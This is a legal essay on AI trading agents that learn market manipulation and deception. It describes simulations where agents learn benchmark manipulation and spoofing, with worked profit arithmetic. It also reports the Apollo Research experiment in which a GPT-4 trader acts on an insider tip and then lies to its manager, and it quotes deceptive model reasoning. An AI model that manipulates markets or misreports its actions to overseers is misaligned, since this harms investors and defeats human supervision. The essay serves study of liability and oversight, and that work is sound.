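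A trader who copied the Norwegian scheme in the US could not safely rely on the Norwegian acquittal. The usual explanation for that acquittal is that the trades were genuine and the algorithm set its own prices. It correctly detected that somebody was buying but responded badly. Athena's purchases just before the close were also genuine, yet the SEC treated them as fraud because they were meant to move the price. The harm did differ, since Athena's trades affected everyone who bought or sold at the closing price, whereas the main loser in Norway was the algorithm's owner.

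Two recent US cases involve cryptocurrency systems that run without a human operator approving each transaction. In October 2022, Avraham Eisenberg took about $110 million from Mango Markets, an automated trading and lending platform. He opened both sides of a large futures position in the platform's own token, then bought the token on other exchanges until its price rose more than tenfold. The platform automatically raised the value of his winning position and let him borrow against it.

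A jury convicted Eisenberg of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud in 2024, but Judge Arun Subramanian overturned all three convictions in May 2025. He threw out the two commodities convictions because prosecutors had brought those charges in the wrong district, so he did not decide that the trading was lawful. He acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud for "insufficient evidence of falsity" (WilmerHale, *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases*, 2025). The platform had no rules about borrowing, no ban on manipulation and no formal requirement to repay.

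Prosecutors had argued that by pressing a button marked "borrow", Eisenberg implied that his collateral was valuable. Subramanian replied that the platform itself measured the collateral's actual value, according to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*. "Actual value" is a generous term for a price Eisenberg had just inflated, but the inflation was covered by the manipulation charge, which failed on the unrelated issue of location. The government argues on appeal that Subramanian ignored critical evidence and read the law too narrowly. No ruling on the appeal appears to have been issued by early December 2026.

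The other case concerned two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, and trading bots that look for pending purchases on the Ethereum network, buy just before them, and sell just after at the higher price. In April 2023 the brothers proposed purchases as bait. Software called MEV-Boost was supposed to hide the bots' orders until the participant approving that batch of transactions had signed it. The brothers, who had arranged to be that participant, sent an invalid signature, which led the software to reveal the orders. They then replaced their bait purchases with sales and took about $25 million in 12 seconds.

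Their jury deadlocked in November 2025 (Bloomberg Law's *MIT Grad Brothers Fraud Jury Unable to Reach a Verdict*, 2025). At a later hearing, prosecutors argued that both the switched purchases and the invalid signature were deceptive. The defence answered that the bait transactions contained no promise about transaction order, and cited Eisenberg's acquittal (DL News' *Court dispatch*).

On November 16, 2026, Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted the brothers. She found no evidence of a material misrepresentation and noted that the transactions "were not placed on a regulated market with rules prohibiting this conduct" (quoted in The Jerusalem Post, *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*). The false data the brothers sent did not change how the receiving software behaved, according to Chowdhary (2026), *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal*.

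This case is almost certainly over, because the US Supreme Court held in 1977 that prosecutors cannot appeal when a judge acquits a defendant after a jury has deadlocked. They can appeal Eisenberg's acquittal, however, because his jury had already found him guilty and a higher court could restore that verdict.

The prosecutions failed because the judges found no false statement that mattered to the program's decision. Neither judge is reported to have held that a program cannot be deceived. A spoofer on a futures exchange would struggle to use the same defence, because other traders' algorithms respond to the false orders and the exchange's rules forbid such orders.

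Some charges, unlike the spoofing ban, require deception. For these, a court could adapt Mance's method and ask whether a reasonable trader with the same information would have been misled. Layered orders would probably mislead such a trader. Timber Hill's algorithm is different, because a human market maker would surely have stopped raising the price after a few tiny purchases. The method would be less helpful if the victim were a learning agent. Such an agent might respond to a pattern of small orders that no human trader would treat as a signal, and another agent might discover and exploit the pattern. The victim's owner would lose money, but it would be hard to identify anything false in the orders or anyone who had meant to deceive.

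## The Michigan experiments: agents that learn to manipulate when told only to profit

Most of the evidence that a trading agent can discover manipulation on its own comes from simulated markets. The experiments that have most influenced US lawmakers took place at the University of Michigan, where law professors Michael Barr and Gabriel Rauterberg worked with computer scientists Megan Shearer and Michael Wellman. They set out their legal concerns in a 2021 draft, *The Coming Failure of Manipulation Law?*, and their research partly inspired the FAIRR Act.

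*How Artificial Intelligence Will Shape Securities Regulation* (Rauterberg, 2025) describes the main result of the Michigan experiments, which is that agents trained only to maximise profit learned to move a benchmark by trading at a loss. If a person had done this intentionally, it would plausibly be illegal manipulation.

### How moving a benchmark can pay

A benchmark is a reference price that determines payments under other contracts. For example, a company that has agreed to sell a large block of shares at a certain day's closing price would gain on the whole block if a few late trades pushed that price up. US and UK regulators have fined six banks more than $5 billion for manipulating foreign exchange benchmarks.

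The Michigan group used the volume-weighted average price as its benchmark, which is the total money paid for a security divided by the number of units traded. Duffie and Dworczak show in *Robust Benchmark Design* that this is the best linear unbiased formula if the benchmark's administrator cannot stop traders from splitting up their trades. The agents were therefore not exploiting an unusually weak benchmark.

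Suppose other traders exchange 900 shares at $100, and an agent buys 100 shares at $101. The benchmark is (900 × $100 + 100 × $101) ÷ 1,000, or $100.10. The agent overpays by $1 a share and loses $100. But it also holds a contract on 10,000 units that pays $1 per unit for every dollar the benchmark rises, so the $0.10 rise earns it $1,000, and it makes $900 overall. The people who sold it the shares gain $100, and the other party to the contract loses $1,000.

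More generally, let other traders exchange V shares while the agent buys q shares at d dollars above the market price. The benchmark rises by qd/(V + q). With a contract on K units, the agent's profit is:

K × qd/(V + q) − qd = qd × [K/(V + q) − 1]

The profit is positive whenever K is greater than V + q, that is, when the contract covers more units than all traders combined trade in the market. The premium d changes the size of the profit but not whether there is one.

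In this example, the agent would do best to buy 2,100 shares, or 70 percent of all the shares traded. It would lose $2,100 on them, but the benchmark would rise to $100.70 and the contract would pay $7,000, leaving a profit of $4,900. Each increase up to 2,100 shares raises the reward, so training would lead the agent from small purchases to large ones.

The arithmetic assumes that enough shares are for sale at $101 and that nobody reacts to the agent's purchases. The scheme would work with a smaller contract if other traders followed the agent's price upwards, but it would cost more if sellers noticed the agent's hurry and raised their prices. Zhang (2019) notes that the contracts tied to a benchmark often far exceed the trading that sets it, although one firm would have to hold a great many of them.

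### The simulated market

The group started with a manipulator that did not learn. *An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation* (Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman, 2019) describes a simulated market for a single security, with an order book like a real exchange's. Each session lasts 10,000 steps. The security's underlying value varies randomly around 100,000 price units, and ten background traders receive imprecise readings of it. Each trader also has private reasons to own or sell the security, as real investors do.

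A background trader arrives about 50 times in a session. Each time, it cancels any open order it has, decides at random whether to buy or sell one unit, and sets a price that would give it a random margin of profit. If an order in the book offers enough of that profit, the trader accepts it. Economists call such traders zero-intelligence agents because they follow a simple rule and do not plan.

The manipulator is an eleventh trader that follows almost the same rule. It also holds a contract on 40 units of the benchmark, four times the largest position that any trader can hold in the market. To influence the benchmark, it can shift all its prices up or down by 0, 500, 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000. The researchers ran each combination of strategies at least 50,000 times and looked for an equilibrium, in which no trader could do better by switching to another strategy. In every type of market they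 tried, they found an equilibrium in which the manipulator shifted its prices by 2,500, about 2.5 percent of the security's usual value.

This first manipulator learned only how far to shift its prices, because the researchers had written the tactic. *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022) reports the later experiments, in which the group trained agents with two reinforcement learning methods. A deep Q-network estimates the future reward from each action on a fixed list, such as bidding at one of several prices, and normally takes the action with the highest estimate. The other method, deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), can choose any value within a range. One neural network outputs the value and another estimates the reward it will bring. Training adjusts the first network to output values with higher estimates.

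In both cases the agent's reward was its total profit, including any gain or loss on the contract. Both methods produced agents that traded heavily at a loss to move the benchmark and made more on the contract than they lost on the trades.

| Who | Effect of the manipulation |
|---|---|
| The manipulator, on its trades | Loses |
| The manipulator, on its contract | Gains more than it loses on its trades |
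| The ten background traders | Gain |
| All eleven, counting only their trades | Lose |
| Outsiders on the other side of the benchmark | Lose |

The background traders gain because the manipulator buys from them at high prices or sells to them at low ones. Their gain is smaller than the manipulator's trading loss because the manipulator's prices also lead them to take positions they would not otherwise want. The outsiders were not part of the simulation, so their loss is inferred from the assumption that every dollar the manipulator makes on its contract comes from somebody else.

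These results suggest that such manipulation could go unreported for a long time. The other traders see the odd prices but profit from them, while the losers may be investors who never look at the order book.

Rauterberg treats the two learning methods as two distinct "proofs" that an agent can learn to manipulate, because the group trained the agents independently. That is fair for the learning itself, but both agents faced the same kind of simple background traders and had the same kind of contract. If real traders behave very differently, both results could fail for the same reason.

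### Why the agent's own price impact matters

An agent can learn to manipulate a price only if its trades move that price during training. Many developers train agents on recorded prices, which stay the same whatever the agent does. In the worked example, the recorded benchmark would stay at $100, so the agent would lose $100 by overpaying and gain nothing on its contract. The agent would soon learn not to make the purchase.

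Takanobu Mizuta tested whether a trading program told only to make a profit would learn to manipulate the market in *Can an AI perform market manipulation at its own discretion?* (2020). Mizuta used a genetic algorithm, which keeps the most profitable of many candidate strategies and varies them at random to produce the next set. Manipulation appeared only when the program could learn how its own trades affected prices. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) describes the strategy it found as a pump-and-dump. The simulated market included trend-following traders, so the program could start a price rise by buying and then sell to the traders who joined in.

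Training an agent in a market that responds to its orders is not evidence of bad intent. A fund that wants an agent to buy a million shares cheaply needs it to learn that large orders push the price up, because the agent is supposed to avoid that cost. An agent trained only on recorded prices would probably trade too aggressively. If it kept learning after deployment, it could discover its price impact in the real market, where its developer would have less opportunity to notice.

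Tsaknaki and her co-authors used DDPG to see how easily an agent could find such a strategy. Their agent trades for 21 steps and must finish with no shares. Larger orders move the price further, but not in proportion: an order ten times as large moves it only about 26 percent further. A trader can therefore push the price up with many small purchases and sell everything in a few large orders that push it down by less. (Timber Hill's algorithm, which the Norwegian day traders exploited, was an extreme case because the size of an order made no difference at all.)

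The agent did not know the rule linking order size to price. The researchers compared it with a conventional method that was given the form of the rule and only had to estimate the numbers in it. At moderate volatility (the amount of random movement in the price), the agent found profitable manipulation and did better than the conventional method. At low volatility, the conventional method did better because its estimates were very accurate. At high volatility, neither method could find the manipulation.

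A rough calculation shows why random price movement is such an obstacle. Suppose a purchase raises the price by one cent, while news and other trading typically move it by ten cents in either direction. After 400 purchases, the agent's estimate of its effect still has a random error of about half a cent, which makes the effect only just detectable. A simulation can run 400 trials in moments, but each trial in a real market costs money.

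This experiment is weaker evidence than the Michigan results in one respect. The agent must start and finish with no shares, and prices have no trend of their own, so it can make an expected profit only by exploiting its own effect on the price. The experiment therefore shows that the agent could find the manipulation, but not that it would prefer manipulation to an honest strategy.

### Agents that learn to spoof

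Moving a benchmark requires real trades, as it did for Athena. Spoofing depends on orders that mislead other traders, so it can work only where they pay attention to the order book. The simulations in Gu et al. (2024) include zero-intelligence traders, which ignore the book, and traders that use it to predict prices and are vulnerable to spoofing.

In *Learning Not to Spoof* (2023), the computer scientist David Byrd put a hand-written spoofer into a simulated market and trained a program to recognise its pattern of orders. He then replaced the spoofer with a simple agent trained to maximise profit. The agent learned to spoof on its own, and spoofing was the most profitable strategy available.

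In the last stage, Byrd used the recognition program to reduce the agent's reward whenever its orders resembled spoofing. The agent stopped spoofing and still made money, though less than before. This may be the most important part of the work for the law, because it suggests that a developer can prevent spoofing and still have a profitable agent. However, the recognition program learned from examples of one spoofer, and an agent might find a profitable form of spoofing that looks different.

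Byrd's later paper, *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (2025), examines pump-and-dump schemes and argues that an agent connected to a language model can now learn to move prices by publishing text.

*Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, by Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas at Oxford (first circulated in 2023, revised in 2025), mathematically derives the best strategy for a market maker and shows when that strategy includes spoofing. Because the result doesn't depend on one particular agent, it applies to any learning algorithm of the usual kind that finds the best strategy.

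Their market maker's objective is to make money without holding too many shares for too long. It can place ordinary orders of different sizes at the best bid and the best offer, but it has no separate action for spoofing. To buy, it can place a large offer, which prompts other traders to sell, and then a bid, which is now more likely to fill. This sequence amounts to spoofing, even though each order in it is ordinary.

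The market maker risks someone accepting the large offer and leaving it with an unwanted position. A market maker that is more tolerant of this risk will spoof more often, and one that strongly dislikes it may not spoof at all. Spoofing also becomes less attractive as the gap between the best bid and the best offer narrows.

Cartea and his co-authors based the market conditions in their model on Nasdaq data for April 2023. Traders sent about 0.18 immediate sell orders a second for Apple shares when the best bid and offer were roughly the same size, but about 0.61 when the offer was much larger. In every stock they examined, an algorithm would learn to spoof if its risk tolerance fell within a certain range.

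The data are less uniform than that conclusion suggests. When the book was lopsided, the number of sell orders rose in all six stocks with reported figures, but the orders were smaller. For Microsoft and Tesla, the number of shares sold per second fell. A market maker that wants to buy a large position might therefore gain little from spoofing those two stocks, even if a small bid became more likely to fill.

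The Oxford model also includes large orders that the market maker would be glad to trade. If someone accepts its large offer, the market maker can quickly buy the shares back while other traders are still selling. The US spoofing ban might not cover a futures trader who used this tactic, because the trader would not intend to cancel the order. In that case, a regulator would have to rely on a broader rule against manipulation, even though the order misleads other traders just as much.

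Some other simulations contain manipulative agents but provide no evidence that agents discover manipulation. *Learning Unfair Trading* (2015) gave its agent a choice between honest and manipulative actions, and the agent learned when manipulation was profitable. The paper suggested that large enough fines would make the agent choose the honest actions. *Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (2026) models manipulation by rewarding traders for trading in high volume and for following recent price movements.

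### From simulated to real markets

Simulations are good at showing that something can happen and why. They also remove the usual uncertainty about intent, because the researchers know exactly what they asked the agent to do. But they cannot show how often real agents manipulate markets, and no public case has yet shown this either.

The main reason for caution is that the other traders are simple. The background traders in the 2019 Michigan experiment could choose from five settings of one rule, but they could not learn that a particular trader always overpaid. Real firms look for such patterns and might raise their prices when the manipulator needed to buy, which would make the scheme more expensive.

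Other learning agents may also interfere. *Deep Learning to Trade* (2025) reports that when several agents learn at once, each makes the others' results harder to learn from, and their profits fall. It advises caution about extrapolating from studies in which only one part of the market adapts, which include the Michigan experiments and most of the work on spoofing. However, the Oxford group found that two market makers' algorithms could learn to coordinate their spoofing, so learning agents do not always obstruct one another.

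Real markets also have fees, position limits, surveillance and fines, which the simulations mostly leave out. Each lowers the profit from manipulation, but an agent does not respond to a fine that was never part of its reward. If the firm pays the fine a year later and nobody retrains the agent, the agent will keep manipulating.

Research with real data can answer some of these doubts. Fabre and Challet (2025), in *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks*, trained a network on detailed records from cryptocurrency exchanges to predict how prices move after new orders of different sizes and at different distances from the best price. Such a model can help identify orders that could mislead the market, but not whether a person or a learning agent chose them. Reinforcement learning is in use in real markets. Dou et al. (2025) note that the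 SEC has approved a Nasdaq order type that relies on it, although this is an exchange service rather than a trader seeking profit.

The evidence is strong enough to treat learned manipulation as a real risk for an agent that can move prices and profits from doing so, but it does not show that every agent rewarded for profit will manipulate the market.

### The liability gap

Legal scholars had worried about this before the Michigan experiments. Gregory Scopino, in *Do Automated Trading Systems Dream of Manipulating the Price of Futures Contracts?* (2015), argued that rules written around a human trader's state of mind are a poor fit for automated trading. Yesha Yadav, in *The Failure of Liability in Modern Markets* (2016), doubted that negligence would work much better than intent, because even a carefully designed algorithm can behave unpredictably when it interacts with other firms' algorithms.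 Yavar Bathaee's *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (2018) applied similar reasoning to machine learning in general.

In the worked example, the agent bought 100 shares at $101 because similar purchases had earned a high reward in training. A human trader would struggle to explain this purchase, since the only obvious reason to overpay is the contract. But the engineer who trained the agent never decided to overpay, and the managers saw only that the agent made money. As with Peterson and Nolette's startup, there may be nobody whose state of mind makes the firm liable.

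The scholars' other concern is causation, which raises two separate difficulties. One is to show that the agent's trades distorted the price. A researcher can run the same simulated market again without the agent and compare the benchmarks, but an investigator has to estimate what would have happened. There may also be an innocent explanation for the trades. Cornerstone Research's *A Contextual Approach to Benchmark Manipulation Claims* points out that hedging and index funds' routine adjustments often produce the same patterns around the time that a benchmark is set. (Cornerstone is a consultancy that provides expert analysis in such disputes.)

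This difficulty mainly affects private investors, who must show that the manipulation caused their losses. The SEC does not have to prove that any investor lost money, and spoofing is illegal even if it does not affect the price. The CFTC would face the same difficulty if it accused a firm of creating an artificial price.

Bathaee was more concerned with the link between the human decision and the agent's conduct. Courts generally hold people responsible only for the kinds of harm they could reasonably have foreseen. If nobody can predict what a learning system will do, its developer can argue that the harm was too remote from anything the developer chose. This part of the argument is weaker now, because researchers have since predicted the behaviour and published the conditions under which it occurs.

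### Whether the manipulation was foreseeable

A firm that deploys a profit-seeking agent today can find published simulations of benchmark manipulation, pump-and-dump schemes and spoofing. Regulators and international bodies have also issued warnings, including two cited by Cartea and his co-authors, from the OECD in 2021 and the Dutch financial markets regulator in 2023. A large trading firm would struggle to claim that nobody could have imagined its agent manipulating a market.

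A court would not usually require the firm to have foreseen the exact sequence of orders. It would be enough that manipulation was a foreseeable result of training an agent to profit in a market it could move. The research therefore largely answers Bathaee's objection about causation, at least for the forms of manipulation that researchers have already described.

It does much less to establish recklessness, because the published results show a danger only in some agents under some conditions. A firm could reply that its market was too volatile for an agent to detect its own price impact, or that it had trained the agent to avoid the positions that make spoofing worthwhile. Tsaknaki's and Cartea's findings would support those replies. Even if the firm never considered the risk, that failure would look more like negligence, which is not enough for liability under section 10(b).

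The case for recklessness becomes stronger as the danger becomes more specific to the firm's own agent.

| What the firm knew before deployment | Most likely state of mind |
|---|---|
| Some agents trained for profit have learned to manipulate simulated markets | Negligence, if the firm ran no relevant tests |
| Its own agent could trade in a benchmark and earned a reward when that benchmark moved | Negligence, or recklessness if staff had recognised the incentive |
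| Its own agent overpaid in tests and moved the benchmark | Recklessness, if the firm deployed it unchanged |
| The agent's profit depended on moving the benchmark, and the firm chose it for that reason | Intent |

The second row describes the Michigan design. The agents were not told to manipulate, but their designers included the contract in their reward and let them trade in the market that determined its value. A trading firm could avoid this design by rewarding the agent only for its trading profit and leaving the contract to another department. If an engineer suggested that separation and a manager rejected it because profits would fall, a regulator would have good evidence of recklessness. Spoofing has no equally simple warning sign, because an agent can learn it when rewarded only for ordinary trading profits.

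If a court found only negligence, the result might depend on whether the agent bought or sold. Section 17(a)(3) covers the offer or sale of securities, so it could apply to an agent that sold shares to push a benchmark down. It would be harder to apply to an agent that bought shares to push the benchmark up, even if the firm had been equally careless. If the contract required the firm to sell shares at the inflated price, the SEC could perhaps rely on that contract instead. For futures, the CFTC would have to rely on the duty to supervise, where that duty applies.

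This gap is real but narrower than Scopino, Yadav and Bathaee feared. It protects a firm that was careless before deployment and did not notice the manipulation afterwards. Rauterberg would close it by relying less on proof of intent and more on rules that prevent harmful trading.

The gap may also shrink without a change in the statutes, because recklessness is judged partly against what competent firms do. Cartea and his co-authors describe their conditions as simple to apply, and developers can use Byrd's method to discourage spoofing once they have found it. In 2021, a firm that ran no such tests would have been like most of its competitors. If testing becomes routine, a firm that skips it will find it harder to describe its failure as an ordinary mistake.

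## The Apollo Research experiment: a language model that trades on inside information and hides it

The agents in the Michigan experiments produced only orders. An agent built on a language model also writes text, so it can record its reasons before a trade and report to a manager afterwards, and the two accounts may contradict each other. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation in London, demonstrated this in November 2023 with OpenAI's GPT-4. The experiment concerned insider dealing, which is trading on important information that is not yet public.

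### The firm, the tip and the false report

Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn describe the experiment in *Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put Under Pressure* (2023). GPT-4 played Alpha, an automated trader managing a portfolio for an invented firm, WhiteStone. The researchers wrote the messages from Alpha's colleagues and gave the model a space for reasoning, hidden from its simulated manager, Amy.

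*An AI bot performed insider trading and deceived its users* (Hogg, 2023) recounts a version of the scenario that Apollo showed at the UK's AI summit that month. WhiteStone had struggled for several quarters and badly needed a recovery. Alpha then received news of a surprise merger that would sharply raise one company's share price, with a warning that WhiteStone's management would not be happy to discover a trade based on it. At first Alpha declined to trade because of the risk. It then received messages saying that the announcement was only hours away, that a downturn could finish the firm, and that "We're all counting on you". Alpha wrote that the risk of doing nothing "seems to outweigh the insider trading risk" and made the trade. It told Amy that it had based the decision on market information and internal discussion, and it lied again when she asked directly about the tip.

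Over many runs of the standard scenario, GPT-4 traded on the tip roughly three-quarters of the time. In about nine out of ten of those cases, it then hid the real reason from its manager, though nobody had told it to lie. It traded much less often when the researchers reduced the pressure. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) points out that the probability of the trade also changed substantially as the general instructions went from permissive to strongly discouraging.

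The warning in the scenario was also weak by industry standards. Alpha received it as a remark in a message, and nothing stopped the order. A real investment firm that learned of a secret merger would normally put the company on a restricted list, and its trading system would then block any order to buy the shares.

### What later models do

GPT-4 is long out of date, so its rates are weak evidence about trading agents in use today. *When Agents Collude* (Onyame, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) ran the scenario on seven freely downloadable models from the Llama, Gemma and DeepSeek families. It combined four sets of instructions, from "ethical" to "ruthless", with five kinds of pressure, and ran each combination 100 times per model. It also tested a team of three agents, where one gathered information, another recommended a strategy, and the third traded and reported to the manager.

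| What happened | One agent | Team of three |
|---|---|---|
| Traded on the tip | 35.4% | 68.2% |
| Hid the tip in the report, if it had traded | 90.8% | 91.4% |
| Kept up the false account when questioned, if it had hidden the tip | 96.5% | 99.8% |
| All of these, as a share of all runs | 31.0% | 62.2% |

Agents working in a team were much more likely to trade on the tip, but those that traded nearly always hid the reason, about as often as agents working alone. A manager who asks an agent whether it broke the rules will therefore learn very little. When the firm's survival was at stake, teams traded on the tip in 95.6 percent of runs, and the rate stayed high even under ethical instructions.

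Training had a larger effect. Onyame and colleagues trained the models on general examples of honesty, none of which involved insider dealing, and then used a small honest model to correct each model's answers. The share of runs that ended in sustained deception fell from 31 to 6 percent for single agents and from 62 to 15 percent for teams. A developer who knows of such a method and does not use it would find it harder to argue that the deception was unavoidable.

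These seven models are much weaker than the best models of 2026, and the evidence on stronger models is less direct. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 deceived less often than o3, an earlier OpenAI model, but still sometimes gave auditors falsified measurements to avoid a regulatory violation. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page lists low rates of covert deception for a 2026 OpenAI model, similar to the rates for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3 Codex. *Business Arena* (2026) reports that in a simulated marketplace, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 committed no violations that drew a fine, while a weaker model, MiniMax M2.5, averaged 22.7 such violations.

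The effect of pressure is less consistent than the 2023 result suggested. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) found no detectable link between an agent's falling revenue and misleading messages, although its estimates were too imprecise to rule out a sizeable effect. Apollo Research had applied pressure much more bluntly, by telling the model that its firm might collapse. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) tested twelve models as purchasing agents and found that their compliance rates differed by up to 46 percentage points under identical conditions. Benchmark scores did not predict which models would comply.

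The best current models probably commit this offence far less often than GPT-4 did. But the scenario has been public since 2023, and newer models may have been trained on descriptions of it, so their good behaviour there is weak evidence of how they would behave given an unfamiliar opportunity for misconduct. A firm would learn more by testing its own agent, with its own instructions, on an unpublished scenario.

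### Misleading posts and broken rules

In Apollo's scenario, the model made the false statement to its manager after the trade. David Byrd's *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* examines false or slanted statements that go to the market and help the trade itself. At each step of its simulation, a reinforcement learning agent produced one number for how many shares to buy or sell and another for a mood, from extremely negative to extremely positive. A small language model then wrote a social media post in that mood about the stock. Another simulated trader read a sample of posts and traded in the direction of the prevailing mood.

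The agent was told only to maximise its reward and had no information about what its second number did. It still learned to choose moods that moved the other trader in a helpful direction. The agent's average daily profit across nine securities rose from about $533 to $803, while the other trader's average loss grew by 14 percent.

That loss grew by only about $2.50 a day, so it explains very little of the agent's extra $270. Most of the gain must have come from trading against recorded Nasdaq orders, whose owners could not react. Results also varied widely between runs, and profits fell for two of the nine securities. The experiment is better evidence that an agent can learn to slant its posts than of how much money this would make. In *Trading bots are evolving*, Butler reports that a spokesperson for ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, called manipulation by AI bots "a realistic concern"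 but had no specific information that it was already happening.

An investigator would find no statement of motive in the text from Byrd's agent, because the trading part wrote nothing and the language model was told to be positive about a share but not what the agent held. Each part looks harmless when examined separately.

Other researchers have studied whether models understand the rules, including Pandey and Rajwal in *Evaluating the Ethical Judgment of Large Language Models in Financial Market Abuse Cases* (2025). In *ReguSim* (2026), Luo, Jiang and colleagues made models trade under written rules and had a separate program check every order. They found that a model that judges a case correctly may still trade badly.

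One example comes from DeepSeek V4 Pro. The rules banned trades more than 10 percent from the previous day's closing price of $102.30, which put the upper limit at $112.53. The model wrote that the price had risen 15.4 percent to $118.10, "far exceeding the 10% daily band". It then tried to sell 900 shares at that price and stated that the order complied with every rule.

Stronger models made fewer such mistakes. The checking program rejected 8.9 percent of orders from GPT-6 Astra and 11.5 percent from Claude Fable, mostly for breaking market rules. Some of these orders depended on details the model could not see, such as how many of its shares it had bought that day. Luo and colleagues expressly decline to infer intent from an invalid order. The DeepSeek example supports their caution, because a trader who meant to break the price limit would be unlikely to write down the figures that proved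 the breach.

### What the written reasoning proves

Suppose prosecutors obtain Alpha's private notes, including the sentence about the insider trading risk. In a similar case from Onyame and colleagues, Llama 3.1 wrote "I therefore need to formulate a deceptive response" before telling its manager that the purchase was lucky timing. If a human trader had written either note, it would be close to a full confession.

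US securities fraud law, which covers most insider dealing, depends on a person's state of mind, and neither Alpha nor Llama is a person. This also affects how a court could use the notes as evidence. Courts generally exclude hearsay, meaning a person's out-of-court statements offered as proof of what they state. Federal courts have mostly held that a machine's own output is not hearsay, because no person made the statement. The notes might therefore reach the jury fairly easily, but for the same reason they would not be anyone's confession.

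The notes would still be useful as evidence against people. If Amy had read them before the merger became public and left the position open, they would show what she knew. If she never opened them, they would show only what she could have found out.

The second difficulty is that the notes may not describe what produced the trade. Shkolnikov illustrates this with a guessing game in which he told two models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". At that point the text was the same in every run, so no run could contain a choice of its own. When he later asked which option the model had chosen, the answers were spread across all ten. Once he had placed one of those answers in the conversation, the models stuck to it about 99 percent of the time and gave reasons for it. The software had drawn that answer at random, so the reasons cannot have caused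 it.

The same doubt applies to what Alpha told Amy after the trade, and would apply even if Alpha had admitted everything. Notes written before the trade are better evidence because they become part of the model's input and can influence the order it places. But they may still leave out what mattered most. For example, a model might write two paragraphs about the firm's survival when it would have bought the shares anyway.

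Chance also affects a model's answers. A language model gives each possible next word a score, and the surrounding software usually picks at random from the likelier ones. Shkolnikov found that models sometimes gave a false answer even though they had scored the true one higher. This is a good reason not to read much into a single transcript, such as the one Apollo showed at the summit. Chance is a weaker objection to Onyame's experiment, in which single agents hid the tip in 90.8 percent of trading runs, because occasional unlucky draws would not produce such a consistent result.

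Shkolnikov's most interesting test for a lawyer varied what Amy knew. In the first version she had already seen the tip, so a denial could not mislead her, while in the second she knew only what Alpha reported, so it could. Gemma's preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher in the second version, and Qwen's was 13 points higher. This looks much like an aim to deceive. However, the difference shrank to 8 points for Gemma and 1 point for Qwen when he phrased the questions negatively, and he argues that any such aim could have come from the prompt or the training data. A court would probably care less about where the aim came from than about whether a human shared it.

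An investigator could learn more by running the agent again, which is impossible with a human trader. Suppose that Alpha buys the shares in 70 of 100 reruns with the tip in its messages and in 5 of 100 with the tip deleted. About 65 of the 70 purchases then depended on the tip, whatever Alpha wrote in its notes. The investigator would need the complete log, the original settings and the same version of the model, which a developer may have withdrawn by the time a case begins. Regulators could reasonably require firms to keep the log and settings.

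It may also be possible to look inside the model. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo trained probes, simple statistical tests that read a model's internal activity, to detect deception. They tried the probes on a Llama model that was concealing insider trading. A probe does not rely on the model's description of itself, but its results are also evidence about the program, not about Amy.

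Written explanations can make supervision worse. Luo and colleagues asked models to review 128 orders that the checking program had rejected. Claude Fable wrongly approved 8 when given only the order, the account and the rules, and 19 when also given the trader's explanation. Instructing it to check the explanation against the rules cut the number to 2. A firm that uses one model to supervise another should probably show the supervisor the orders before the trader's explanations.

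### The position of the firm

WhiteStone told its agent, Alpha, not to use the tip, received a false report, and kept the profit. Insider dealing is illegal in the US only if somebody breached a duty by using the information or passing it on, and a person who trades on a tip must have known, or had reason to know, of the breach. We assume that the tip came from a banker who had promised to keep the merger secret, and that a WhiteStone employee, called Sally as in the experiment, forwarded it to Alpha.

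Under the SEC's Rule 10b5-1, a person trades "on the basis of" inside information if the person was aware of it when trading. A firm has a defence if it can show that the individual who made the investment decision did not know the information, and that the firm had reasonable policies to keep it from influencing such decisions. This defence suits a bank whose merger advisers have inside information that its traders lack.

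WhiteStone could argue that no individual who knew about the merger decided to buy. The SEC would answer that no individual decided to buy at all, and that a firm whose staff can forward inside information to its trading software does not have reasonable policies. The SEC's argument is stronger, but it must still prove scienter, and Sally is the person most likely to have had it. If she forwarded the tip hoping that Alpha would use it, she acted much like a trader who passes a tip to a friend, and her warning about management looks like an attempt to protect herself. If she sent it by mistake, perhaps in a long chain of emails, it is hard to find anyone at WhiteStone who intended or recklessly risked an illegal trade.

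The ban on using the tip helps WhiteStone less than the company might expect. In United States v. Hilton Hotels (1972), a purchasing agent at a Portland hotel had threatened to stop buying from a supplier that would not contribute to a local tourism association, although his managers had told him not to. The appeals court upheld Hilton's conviction under competition law because the law attributes an employee's conduct to the company even when the employee disobeys instructions. An instruction that nobody enforces is especially weak protection. But the purchasing agent was a human whose intention the court could attribute to Hilton. For WhiteStone, the ban matters mainly as evidence of what its managers wanted.

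Alpha's false report helps more because it suggests that Amy did not know the truth, but it helps only with the first trade. Amy asked about the merger because the timing looked suspicious, and the tip was in the agent's messages. If she accepted the denial without checking them, and Alpha did the same thing a month later, the SEC could argue that she had ignored an obvious danger.

Keeping the profit doesn't create scienter, because the guilty state of mind must exist at the time of the trade. Courts can order an innocent party to hand over money that came from someone else's fraud, but that remedy is unavailable if no person committed fraud. WhiteStone might therefore keep a profit that it would have had to surrender if a human trader had made the same purchase.

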